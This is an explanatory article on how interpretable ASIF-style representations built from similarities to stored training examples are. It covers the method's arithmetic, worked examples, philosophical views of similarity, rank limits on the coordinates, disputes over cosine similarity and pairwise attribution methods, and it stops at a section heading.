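# How interpretable are representations built from similarities to stored training examples?

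## How an input is described by its similarity to stored examples

Machine-learning systems usually handle an image or a sentence as a long list of numbers produced by a neural network, and most of these numbers have no meaning that a person could put into words. Another way to describe an input is to store a collection of training examples and record how similar the input is to each one, for example 0.9 to one photograph and 0.1 to another. Each number then corresponds to a particular example, which a person can look at to see what the number refers to.

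In *ASIF*, Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022) present a system that matches pictures with captions by describing each one by its similarity to stored examples. They call its representations "easily interpretable" for this reason. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "interpretable" means.

### Encoders, embeddings and angles

An encoder is a trained network that turns an input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length, called the input's embedding. One of the image encoders in ASIF produces 768 numbers per picture, and another produces 384. Training pushes the encoder to give similar embeddings to inputs that are alike for the purposes of its task, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any individual position in the list.

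Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) showed how arbitrary the individual numbers in an embedding are in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They trained the same small network several times on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing only random factors such as the starting weights. The network reduced each digit to two numbers so that they could plot the result. Each run laid the digits out differently, but the layouts were roughly rotated or mirrored copies of one another. So the first number in one run may have nothing to do with the first number in the next, while the angle between the embeddings of two given digits stays about the same.

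The usual measure of that angle is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

that is, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rotating or mirroring the whole space leaves it unchanged, and so does stretching everything by the same factor. Shifting every embedding by a constant does change it. Moschella and colleagues accept this because networks commonly contain normalisation steps that keep their embeddings centred.

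### The relative representation

If the angles are stable and the raw numbers are not, it makes sense to describe an input by its angles. Moschella and colleagues pick a set of training examples, the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and define the relative representation of an input $x$ as the vector of its similarities to all of them:

$$r(x) = \big(\mathrm{sim}(x, a_1),\ \mathrm{sim}(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{sim}(x, a_n)\big).$$

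Here sim compares the embeddings of the two items, normally by cosine similarity. The vector $r(x)$ has one coordinate per anchor, so two encoders with embeddings of different sizes can produce relative representations of the same size if they use the same number of anchors.

Moschella and colleagues tested whether such vectors carry over from one encoder to another, using two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, that had been trained on different data. They chose 300 words at random as anchors and compared about 20,000 words across the two sets. The average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in the two sets was 0.01 with the raw embeddings and 0.86 with relative representations. With relative representations, the nearest vector in the other set usually belonged to the same word.

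The choice of anchors matters, though perhaps less than expected. The representation collapses if there is only one anchor or if the same anchor is repeated. Otherwise, picking words at random as anchors worked about as well as more careful strategies, such as spreading the anchors as far apart as possible. With a frozen image encoder, accuracy rose steadily as the number of anchors grew.

An anchor can also exist in two forms, such as a product review and its translation. English texts can then be compared with the English versions and Spanish texts with the Spanish ones, so the two sets of vectors have matching coordinates. Moschella and colleagues call these parallel anchors. A classifier trained only to rate English Amazon reviews scored 82.8 out of 100 on Spanish ones when it used relative representations, compared with 43.7 when it used raw embeddings.

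They wanted to make parts of different networks work together, and they mention interpretation only in an appendix, where they remark that one could inspect an anchor "to get a sense of the meaning of that latent dimension". The same six people wrote the ASIF paper, which presents this interpretability as one of its main selling points.

### The ASIF recipe

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, can be used to choose which of several candidate captions best fits a new picture. It can also be used as a classifier, because any set of labels can be turned into captions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a bus"). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images until each picture and its caption were close together in a shared space.

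ASIF links a separately trained image encoder and text encoder without training them together. Comparing their embeddings directly would be meaningless, so ASIF connects them through a collection of stored images paired with their captions. The main experiments used 1.6 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web images. The method relies on similar images tending to have similar captions. If so, the pattern of an image's similarities to the stored images should be much the same as the pattern of its correct caption's similarities to the stored captions.

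In full, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Put every stored image through the image encoder and every stored caption through the text encoder, and save the embeddings.
2. Take a candidate caption and compute its cosine similarity to each of the $n$ stored captions. This gives a relative representation with $n$ coordinates.
3. Keep the $k$ largest coordinates and set the rest to zero (top-k sparsification).
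4. Raise the remaining coordinates to a power $p$, then normalise the vector, which means rescaling it to length 1. Repeat for the other candidates.
5. Take the new picture, compare it with the $n$ stored images, and process the result in the same way with the same $k$ and $p$.
6. Treat the picture's vector as if it were the vector of its ideal caption, and choose the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

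The "as if" in the last step gives ASIF its name. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on ASIF, presents the method as a formalisation of the word "as". The procedure includes discarding the original pairs once the embeddings exist, which fits awkwardly with the claim about interpretability. Predictions can be made without the pairs, but a person needs them to look at the example behind a coordinate, so in practice someone has to keep them.

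Norelli and colleagues used $k = 800$ and $p = 8$, which they tuned on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With this $k$, all but one in 2,000 of the 1.6 million coordinates become zero, which reduces noise. Suppose every stored pair had an irrelevant similarity of 0.1 to both the picture and the caption. Each would add only 0.01 to the comparison, but together they would add 16,000, far more than the 512 added by 800 relevant pairs with a similarity of 0.8 on both sides. The power $p$ further reduces the influence of weaker similarities among the coordinates that remain. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 differ by a factor of 1.5, but their eighth powers differ by a factor of about 26. Norelli and colleagues found that a small $k$ was always crucial, while a power other than 1 was merely helpful.

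Norelli and colleagues report that, with these settings, the method's accuracy is in the same range as CLIP's. Each query must be compared with the whole stored collection, which adds computation at the moment of use. They report that their unoptimised version ran at more than half of CLIP's speed.

### An example with four stored pairs

Suppose the collection holds four pairs, each a photograph and its caption. The photographs show an arch, a bridge, a dog and a victory bus, which carries a winning team through a crowd. The new picture shows a triumphal arch, and the two candidate captions are A ("triumphal arch") and B ("bus"). Let $k = 3$ and $p = 2$. The similarities below are invented, and the number after each arrow is the coordinate after sparsification and squaring.

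| Stored pair | New image | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 0.9 → 0.81 | 0.8 → 0.64 | 0.1 → 0.01 |
| Bridge | 0.6 → 0.36 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.2 → 0.04 |
| Dog | 0.1 → 0 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.05 → 0 |
| Victory bus | 0.8 → 0.64 | 0.2 → 0.04 | 0.7 → 0.49 |

For caption A, the products of matching coordinates are 0.81 × 0.64 for the arch, 0.36 × 0.25 for the bridge and 0.64 × 0.04 for the bus, which add up to 0.634. Dividing this by the product of the two vectors' lengths, 0.7525, gives a score of about 0.84. The same calculation for caption B gives 0.3361 / 0.5376, or about 0.63, so caption A is the closer match.

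The sum also shows where each score came from. The arch pair supplies 82% of A's total, and the bus pair supplies 93% of B's. Without sparsification or squaring, the scores would have been 0.91 for A and 0.78 for B, so these steps widen the gap. With $p = 8$, the gap would be much wider, with scores of 0.93 and 0.36.

The effect of removing a stored pair is just as easy to see. Deleting the arch pair leaves three pairs, including the dog, and all three survive sparsification. Caption A's score drops to 0.62 and caption B's rises to 0.91. Without any retraining, the system now labels a triumphal arch as a bus, because the picture's strongest remaining similarity is to the victory bus.

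### Where the idea comes from

Describing things by their similarity to stored examples is an old idea in statistics. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new item the most common label among the few stored items closest to it. ASIF also keeps all its examples and consults them at the time of use, but it can judge captions that are not in its collection, because it compares the candidate captions with the stored examples too. Norelli and colleagues identify a closer relative, Nadaraya–Watson regression, a 1964 technique that predicts a weighted average of stored outcomes and gives nearer examples more weight. They call their own procedure a hard version of it, with a cut-off. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) reviews another related family of methods. A kernel is a similarity function that behaves like the dot product of two vectors, and cosine similarity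 qualifies. In the paper's introductory example, a new item goes into whichever of two classes it resembles more on average, after a correction for how spread out the classes are. More advanced kernel methods learn a separate weight for each stored example. ASIF learns no weights, and it writes the similarities out as explicit coordinates, whereas a kernel method typically leaves the underlying vectors implicit.

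Psychologists use much the same arithmetic in exemplar theory, which holds that people categorise a new object by comparing it with their memories of earlier members of each category. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, call it the most prominent cognitive theory of categorisation for more than 30 years. In its models, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, so the closest exemplars dominate the total (*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*). ASIF's power $p$ has the same effect. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* applied exemplar models to features from deep networks and found that simple models with one summary per category could predict human choices about as well as models that keep every example. Although this result concerns only the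 prediction of human choices, it is a reason not to assume that a system needs its individual examples just because it stores them.

### Four claims in one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept announcing that their models were interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition". For representations made of similarities, at least four claims are in play:

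- Each coordinate refers to a known example.
- Predictions are traceable, meaning that someone can follow the arithmetic back from an answer to particular stored pairs.
- A person can say what property a coordinate measures.
- People understand the model better for having seen the examples.

Norelli and colleagues make a good case for the first two. Each coordinate is, by construction, the input's similarity to one entry in the collection, so no experiment is needed to find out what it refers to. In an ordinary embedding, there is no entry to look at to learn what the 300th number refers to. Lipton lists decomposability as one notion of interpretability. It requires each part of a model to have an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous inputs. A coordinate with a photograph attached is at least not anonymous. Sparsification also helps, because it leaves 800 examples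 to look at instead of 1.6 million.

Norelli and colleagues argue that ASIF's predictions are traceable because only coordinates that are nonzero in both the picture's vector and the caption's vector can add to the score. There are at most $k$ of these, so computing the prediction also produces a short, complete list of the pairs that contributed to it. For an ordinary trained network, one has to estimate afterwards which training examples influenced an answer, using methods that Norelli and colleagues describe as often computationally demanding and fragile. If a contributing pair in ASIF turns out to be faulty, or its owner withdraws permission to use it, deleting its two embeddings removes it from the collection, and the corrected model is ready in seconds. The four-pair example shows how much such a deletion can change.

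In the example, the trace leads from caption A to the arch pair and the figure of 0.9, and stops there, because the 0.9 came from a neural network as opaque as any other. Norelli acknowledges this and describes a division of labour in which the networks are "mere sensors" and the collection of pairs, which anyone can inspect, connects pictures with words. That is a fair description of the design, but how reassuring it is depends on where one expects mistakes to come from. The trace will reveal a wrong caption in the collection. If the image encoder rates two photographs as similar for a silly reason, the trace will show the photographs but not the reason.

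Transparency also depends on size. In Lipton's strictest sense, it requires that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This takes a few minutes with four pairs, but 800 surviving coordinates require a spreadsheet, and selecting those 800 has already taken 1.6 million comparisons.

It is much harder to say what property a coordinate measures. The new picture in the example has a similarity of 0.8 to the photograph of the victory bus, which might come from the crowd, the stone buildings behind the bus, the daylight, or the low camera angle. Philosophers and psychologists would call each of these a respect of similarity, meaning a property in which two items are alike, and a reader can't tell from the number 0.8 which one is responsible. The captions don't help much, because "triumphal arch" has a similarity of only 0.2 to the bus's caption, so they seem to leave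 out whatever the two photographs share. Some exemplar models in psychology make the relevant properties easier to identify. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items obtained from memory* describes how attention in the Generalized Context Model can change the weight of each feature in the comparison. When the features are properties like the size of a circle or the angle of a line, a researcher can see which of them the similarity depends on, but the cosine of two embeddings isn't broken down into named features like these.

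Suppose the image encoder were replaced with a network whose weights are random. Each coordinate would still refer to a known photograph, and someone could still trace every prediction exactly to particular stored pairs, because both properties come from how the vector is constructed. But the predictions would probably be useless, and the coordinates might not measure anything people have a word for. Whether a coordinate measures something nameable depends on what the encoder has learned, so it has to be tested.

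Unlike the other claims, the claim about understanding is about people. A user might look at the arch and the bridge, feel that they understand the system, and still guess wrong about what it will do with the next picture. Or the examples might help a great deal even though nobody can say in what respect they are similar to the input, much as doctors find it useful to compare a patient with earlier cases. Lipton asks anyone who offers such explanations to state their purpose and show that they achieve it. The experiments in ASIF measure accuracy and analyze individual classifications, but none of them involves users.

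## What the algebra says one coordinate means

In the four-pair example, the new picture had a similarity of 0.8 to the victory bus, but we can't tell from that number what made the two similar. A cosine adds up contributions from everything the encoder responds to, and the coordinate contains only the total.

### Two routes to the same number

Imagine an encoder that produces just two numbers, one for how arch-like a picture is and one for how much stone it shows. The anchor is a photograph of a stone arch, with the embedding $a = (0.8, 0.6)$. Picture $x = (1, 0)$ shows a steel arch, and picture $y = (0.28, 0.96)$ shows a quarry face with a slight curve to it. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is simply the dot product:

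$$a \cdot x = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.8, \qquad a \cdot y = 0.8 \times 0.28 + 0.6 \times 0.96 = 0.224 + 0.576 = 0.8.$$

Both pictures get a coordinate of exactly 0.8. All of the steel arch's coordinate comes from its shape, while 72% of the quarry face's comes from its material. The similarity between the two pictures is only 0.28.

In the plane, $x$ and $y$ are the only directions about 37 degrees from the anchor $a$, one on either side. In three dimensions, such directions form a circle. In the 768 dimensions of the larger image encoder in *ASIF*, they form a 766-dimensional surface. A coordinate of 0.8 therefore puts only one condition on the picture, and more anchors add more conditions. With a second anchor, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, the steel arch gets 0.6 and the quarry face gets 0.936, so the two coordinates together distinguish pictures that have the same similarity to $a$.

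The example is easier to interpret than a real encoder because its axes have names. If we rotate the whole space until the anchor lies along the first axis, the embeddings become $a = (1, 0)$, $x = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $y = (0.8, 0.6)$, and every cosine stays the same. But both pictures now seem to get all of their 0.8 from the first axis. Breaking a cosine down axis by axis therefore shows in what respect two pictures are similar only if the axes correspond to properties.

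Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that training gives a CLIP-style model no reason to line its axes up with properties. If a model scores pairs by cosine, applying the same rotation or reflection to the outputs of both encoders doesn't change any score or the loss. As long as the embeddings point in enough different directions, no other linear transformation leaves the scores unchanged, apart from a uniform change of scale, which normalisation removes. The individual numbers in an embedding therefore have no meaning of their own, but the cosines between pairs stay the same, which is a point in favour of relative representations. Zhao and Li prefer to fix the axes by whitening, which roughly means requiring the embedding's numbers to be uncorrelated across the data. They report that this reveals interpretable concept axes in CLIP models.

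### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Goodman (1972) made much the same complaint about similarity in general. He argued that calling two things alike conveys very little until someone specifies which properties count and how much. In his example, people at an airport would sort the same luggage differently. A bystander may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about destination and ownership.

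Counting shared properties doesn't avoid the choice. Goodman pointed out that if any set of objects counts as a property, every two objects share the same number of properties. Among the four stored photographs in the earlier example, four sets contain both the arch and the bridge, and four contain both the arch and the dog. With $n$ objects, the number is always $2^{n-2}$. One object can be more similar to a second than to a third only if some properties count more than others. An encoder learns such a weighting in training and uses it in every comparison, but a similarity score such as 0.8 doesn't show the weights.

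Another of Goodman's examples has three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, one of a picture's nearest anchors might resemble it in shape, another in material and a third in setting. A user who looks for what they all have in common may find nothing, or may settle on a feature that did not affect the result.

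The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a measure that does state its respects. His contrast model describes each object by a set of features and scores two objects with feature sets $A$ and $B$ as

$$s(A,B) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A).$$

The first term raises the similarity score for features the two items share, and the other two lower it for features that only one of them has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ, the model also allows for asymmetric judgments. For example, people tend to judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Cosine similarity can't reproduce this asymmetry because $a \cdot b$ always equals $b \cdot a$.

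Goodman's complaint loses most of its force against a measure like this, because anyone can look up which features went into the score. A geometric measure can also answer it, for instance by using one space for colour and a separate one for shape. So the difficulty with a relative representation comes from the general-purpose encoder rather than from the notion of similarity. The encoder mixes many respects of similarity into one number without anyone knowing which ones.

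### 1.6 million coordinates from 768 numbers

One might hope that a very large number of anchors makes up for this. To see how much they add, let $u$ be the input's embedding after rescaling to length 1, and let $A$ now stand for the table whose rows are the anchors' embeddings, rescaled in the same way. Before sparsification, and before raising anything to a power, the relative representation is

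$$r = A u.$$

Each coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in $u$, so the representation is a linear map of the normalised embedding. With ASIF's larger image encoder, $A$ has 1.6 million rows and 768 columns. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others, and it can't exceed 768. So at most 768 coordinates are independent, and the remaining coordinates, at least 1,599,232 of them, are weighted sums of those. With the smaller encoder, the limit is 384.

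Three anchors are enough to show this in two dimensions. Suppose we add a photograph of bare rock, $c = (0, 1)$, to the anchors $a$ and $b$. Since $b = 0.75a + 0.35c$, every picture's similarity to $b$ is 0.75 times its similarity to $a$ plus 0.35 times its similarity to $c$. For the steel arch that gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.6, and for the quarry face 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.96 = 0.936, as before. The photograph behind $b$ may be worth looking at, but its coordinate adds no information to the other two.

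The map can also be inverted to recover an embedding from its similarities. Given the quarry face's similarities to $a$ (0.8) and $c$ (0.96), the second number of its embedding must be 0.96, and the first must be (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.96) / 0.8 = 0.28. When there are more anchors than dimensions, a pseudo-inverse finds the embedding that best fits all the coordinates. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, use this to translate between networks. They compute an input's similarities to the anchors in one network, then apply the inverse for the same anchors in another.

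The inversion recovers only an embedding's direction, because cosine similarity discards length. Maiorca and colleagues argue that losing the length does little harm to a typical classifier, since rescaling an embedding mostly changes the classifier's confidence without changing the predicted class. They tested the inversion on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, with five image encoders and 768 anchors, and recovered embeddings with medium to high similarity to the originals.

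Small errors in the coordinates grow when anchors resemble each other. The anchors $a$ and $b$ have a similarity of 0.96. If the coordinate for $a$ is too high by 0.01 and the one for $b$ is too low by 0.01, the recovered numbers are each off by 0.05. Maiorca and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping anchors that are too close to ones already chosen and averaging over several such selections. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, state that cosine similarity has no exact inverse, but they mean an inverse that also restores the vector's length. They note that straight-line distances would allow one if there are more anchors than dimensions.

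If the direction of an embedding can be worked out from its coordinates, the coordinates carry the same information in a different form, and the embedding itself is not considered interpretable. In the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) calls the similarities to anchors "semantic coordinates". The name suits the whole pattern of similarities, which tends to carry over from one network to another, better than it suits any single similarity.

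### Different weights, same model

Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on relative representations. The weights of such a classifier don't necessarily show how important each anchor is, because different sets of weights can describe the same model. Suppose a classifier scores pictures only by their similarity to $b$, so its weights on the anchors $a$, $b$ and $c$ are (0, 1, 0). The weights (0.75, 0, 0.35) and (1.5, −1, 0.7) give every possible picture the same score as it gets from (0, 1, 0). Read as importances, (0, 1, 0) makes $b$ the only anchor that counts, (0.75, 0, 0.35) makes $b$ irrelevant, and (1.5, −1, 0.7) makes similarity to $b$ count against a picture.

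In general, a linear readout with weights $w$ gives

$$w \cdot r = w \cdot (A u) = (A^\top w) \cdot u,$$

which is a linear readout of the embedding itself, with weights $A^\top w$. Any two sets of anchor weights with the same $A^\top w$ are impossible to tell apart by their predictions. With 1.6 million anchors and 768 dimensions, there are at least 1,599,232 independent ways to change the weights without any effect. A training procedure will still return one set, perhaps the one with the smallest weights or the one that uses the fewest anchors. In that case the procedure's preference has selected the anchors, and a different preference would have selected others. The equation also works in reverse, so if the anchors span the space, a linear probe can be written as a sum of similarities.

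ASIF learns no weights, but without sparsification its stored pairs would be interchangeable in a similar way. Let $B$ be the table of stored caption embeddings and $v$ the embedding of a candidate caption. With $p = 1$ and no entries set to zero, the sum of products for a picture and a caption is $u^\top (A^\top B)\, v$. The stored pairs affect this sum only through $A^\top B$, which has one row per image dimension and one column per text dimension, and many different collections of pairs produce the same $A^\top B$.

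In a small example, the two items in each stored pair have the same embedding. One collection holds pairs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second holds pairs at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For any picture and caption, both collections give the same score, which is the dot product of the picture and caption embeddings. The picture (1, 0) and the caption (0.6, 0.8), for instance, score 0.6. The trace through the first collection assigns all of the 0.6 to the pair at (1, 0). The trace through the second assigns 0.768 to the pair at (0.8, 0.6) and −0.168 to the pair at (−0.6, 0.8). Both traces are arithmetically exact, but they are different explanations of the same behaviour.

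### What the zeros mean

Top-k sparsification removes much of this ambiguity. Suppose the anchors are still $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $k = 2$. The steel arch's similarities stay at (0.8, 0.6, 0), but the quarry face's change from (0.8, 0.936, 0.96) to (0, 0.936, 0.96). For the quarry face, the coordinate for $b$ no longer equals 0.75 times the one for $a$ plus 0.35 times the one for $c$, so the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.75, 0, 0.35) now define different models.

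But both pictures have a similarity of exactly 0.8 to $a$, and one of them now has a zero in that coordinate. A zero means that the anchor is not among the picture's $k$ nearest, which depends on the other anchors as much as on this one. There is no fixed cut-off. An unusual picture may keep a similarity of 0.2 because the collection holds nothing closer, while a picture of a famous landmark may lose similarities of 0.7 because hundreds of stored photographs show the same building.

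The values that survive also depend on which other photographs are stored. If we store one more photograph, $d = (0.96, 0.28)$, its similarity to the steel arch is 0.96. The arch's two nearest anchors are now $d$ and $a$, so the coordinate for $b$ drops from 0.6 to zero. Rescaling the vector to length 1 then lowers the coordinate for $a$ from 0.80 to 0.64, although neither the picture nor the photograph behind $a$ has changed. *ASIF* acknowledges this dependence when it describes a prediction that uses 23 stored images, noting that all the other images could be replaced without affecting the computation as long as none of the replacements is more similar to the input.

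Each raw coordinate is the input's similarity to one stored example. In the finished vector, the coordinate also depends on how many closer examples the collection contains, and a user who looks only at the photograph can't see that.

With ASIF's own settings, the sparse vector has 1.6 million zeros, but its 800 nonzero coordinates outnumber the embedding's 768 dimensions. In principle, those coordinates are enough to recover the embedding's direction, because eighth roots undo the eighth power and the final rescaling affects only the length. In practice, the nearest anchors tend to resemble one another, which makes the inversion unstable.

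### Does training settle the cosines?

So far we have taken the cosines as given, but some changes to the embedding space alter them. The table shows how such changes affect the similarities between the anchor $a$ and the two pictures.

| Change applied to every embedding | Anchor and steel arch | Anchor and quarry face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rotation or mirroring | 0.80 | 0.80 |
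| Each embedding rescaled by its own positive factor | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shift by (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Arch axis doubled | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Stone axis doubled | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The steel arch becomes the better match if we double the arch axis, and the quarry face does if we double the stone axis. Stretching an axis gives its property more weight, so it is a geometric version of Goodman's weighting. It would be a problem for relative representations if training didn't determine how much each axis is stretched.

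Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosine similarity between embeddings can depend on a scaling that doesn't affect a model's predictions. They studied linear recommender models, which give every user and item an embedding and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. If one dimension of all the user embeddings is multiplied by 10 and the same dimension of all the item embeddings is divided by 10, the dot products and predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change. In one extreme case, a permissible choice of factors makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item is similar only to itself.

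This freedom exists when the training objective penalises only the size of the two embedding tables' product. When the objective penalises each table separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines capture meaning best. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and the item similarities looked very different from one permissible scaling to the next. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. They suggest training with cosine similarity from the start, or computing similarities in the space of the original data.

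*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, stretching one axis is no longer allowed because it would change the length of some embeddings. Bouhsine's proof skips over the possibility that changes along several axes could cancel out for special arrangements of embeddings, but a large and varied set won't be arranged that way. Zhao and Li's theorem supports the same conclusion for any linear transformation when both encoders are normalised. Bouhsine also concedes that normalising after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the directions.

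*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) makes the opposing case. When a linear layer reads an embedding, multiplying the embedding by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if the layer's weights are adjusted to apply the inverse. Cain did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between embeddings changed by 0.13 on average. The ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared neighbours divided by distinct neighbours) of 0.72. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but an overlap of 0.72 between two sets of ten means that a little over eight stayed, so the share that changed is closer to 16%. In a small image classifier, a distortion that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37% of images a new nearest neighbour,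 while a pure rotation changed none.

Bouhsine and Cain mostly discuss different networks. Bouhsine's defence covers embeddings that are compared by cosine during training, and Cain's objection covers embeddings passed to a linear layer. ASIF appears to contain one of each. Its text encoder is a sentence transformer, a type that Bouhsine lists as normalised during training. Its more accurate image encoder was trained on labels, and such networks usually end in a linear layer. The similarities between captions may therefore be more reliable than those between images, where the stretch may come from side effects of training such as weight decay.

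It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Cain added the distortions by hand, and networks trained in the usual ways might all end up with much the same stretch. The word embeddings that Moschella and colleagues compared are some evidence for that, since their relative representations largely matched. But the Jaccard overlap of their neighbours was only 0.34 to 0.39, so about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets. For a method that keeps only the nearest examples, this low overlap matters more than the overall match.

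### Unique cosines can still mix respects

Bouhsine also counts CLIP as safe, but CLIP's training compares images with captions, while a coordinate compares two images. According to *IsoCLIP* (2026), CLIP's loss relates an image only to texts and to itself, so nothing in it pulls similar images together. In *Cross the Gap* (2025), Marco Mistretta and colleagues argue that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are misaligned for this reason. They report less misalignment when training also includes a loss that pulls together two altered versions of the same image.

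Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the image-to-image cosines cannot go wrong in this way. If there are as many captions as the embedding has dimensions, and no caption's embedding is a weighted sum of the others, then an image's similarities to these captions determine its embedding, by the same inversion that recovers an embedding from its anchors. The image embeddings then determine every cosine between images.

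The cosines are therefore definite, but they may not be useful, so Herzog and Wang also looked at an easy task, finding pictures of cats or of dogs in a mixed collection. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how high the right pictures rank. CLIP scored 99.3 when the query was a text and 87.1 when it was a picture. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored 81.8 and 84.3 with picture queries. Since these networks did worse than CLIP, a missing image-to-image loss can't explain CLIP's lower score with picture queries.

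Herzog and Wang attribute the gap to ambiguity. The word "cat" specifies what to look for, but a photograph of a cat on a sofa could be matched on the cat or the sofa, so a dog on the same sofa may reasonably count as more similar to it than a cat in a tree.

As a remedy, Herzog and Wang kept only the directions along which captions built from class names vary most, and discarded the rest before computing cosines. In the table's terms, this stretches the discarded directions by a factor of zero. Averaged over 13 datasets, the score for retrieving images by class rose from 41.6 to 49.0 for a small CLIP model and from 57.2 to 62.8 for SigLIP, a similar model. When they searched driving scenes by weather or by time of day, the same projection lowered the score by 2.3 and 1.0 points. A weighting that helps compare images in one respect can hurt comparison in another, and a relative representation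 has a single weighting for every anchor and every input. We can't recover from a cosine of 0.8 alone which respects contributed to it, so finding out requires methods that examine the encoder and the two pictures.

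## Attribution experiments: finding out why two items count as similar

To find out whether the crowd makes the new picture similar to the victory bus, someone could paint over the crowd and see how far the similarity drops. Attribution methods, a systematic version of this test, divide a network's output among the parts of its input, such as the patches of a picture or the words of a sentence. But most of them are designed for a network with a single input, and a similarity is computed from two inputs.

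### Why the parts have to come in pairs

Suppose two pictures each show a stone building and a crowd, and their similarity is 0.8. The encoder might match stone with stone and crowd with crowd. Or it might match the stone in each picture with the crowd in the other, perhaps because both have a fine, irregular texture. Suppose each match contributes 0.4 in both cases. A one-input method then gives 0.4 to the stone and 0.4 to the crowd either way, so the heatmaps would look the same, although only the first matching is sensible.

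Similarity is hard to attribute to individual parts of an input because the dot product multiplies each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other. Each part's contribution therefore depends on the other input, so second-order attribution scores pairs of parts, one from each input.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive such scores for any pair of differentiable encoders. They need a reference for each input that carries no information, and they use a black image $r_a$ and a string of padding $r_b$. For part $i$ of image $a$ and part $j$ of caption $b$, the score is

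$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\, J^b_{kj}\Big) (b - r_b)_j.$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the average effect of part $i$ on the $k$-th number of the embedding as the input changes gradually from the black image to the real one. Moeller and colleagues estimate it in 50 steps and call the table of these averages an integrated Jacobian. A pair of parts gets a high score if both move their embeddings in the same direction.

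If $s$ is the similarity, the scores of all pairs add up to $s(a,b) - s(r_a,b) - s(a,r_b) + s(r_a,r_b)$, apart from small errors in the averages. This equals the original similarity only if the references $r_a$ and $r_b$ have no similarity to anything, which is roughly true at best. According to a survey by Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, an exact version exists for text, but it requires fine-tuning the network, so it explains a slightly different network from the original.

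BiLRP, which Oliver Eberle and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, produces a similar table by another route. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one number in the embedding and works backwards, dividing that number at each layer among the units that contributed to it. BiLRP does this for every number in both embeddings and combines the results:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_m, x').$$

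Here $\phi_m$ is the $m$-th of the embedding's $h$ numbers, and $\otimes$ multiplies the share of each part of one input by the share of each part of the other.

Both methods need one backward pass per embedding dimension for each input, and integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at every integration step. With 768 dimensions, BiLRP would need 768 passes for a new picture and 614,400 for the 800 stored pictures that ASIF keeps after sparsification. The results for the stored pictures could be saved and reused, but reading 800 tables of patch pairs would be impractical.

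### What happens when the important patches are removed

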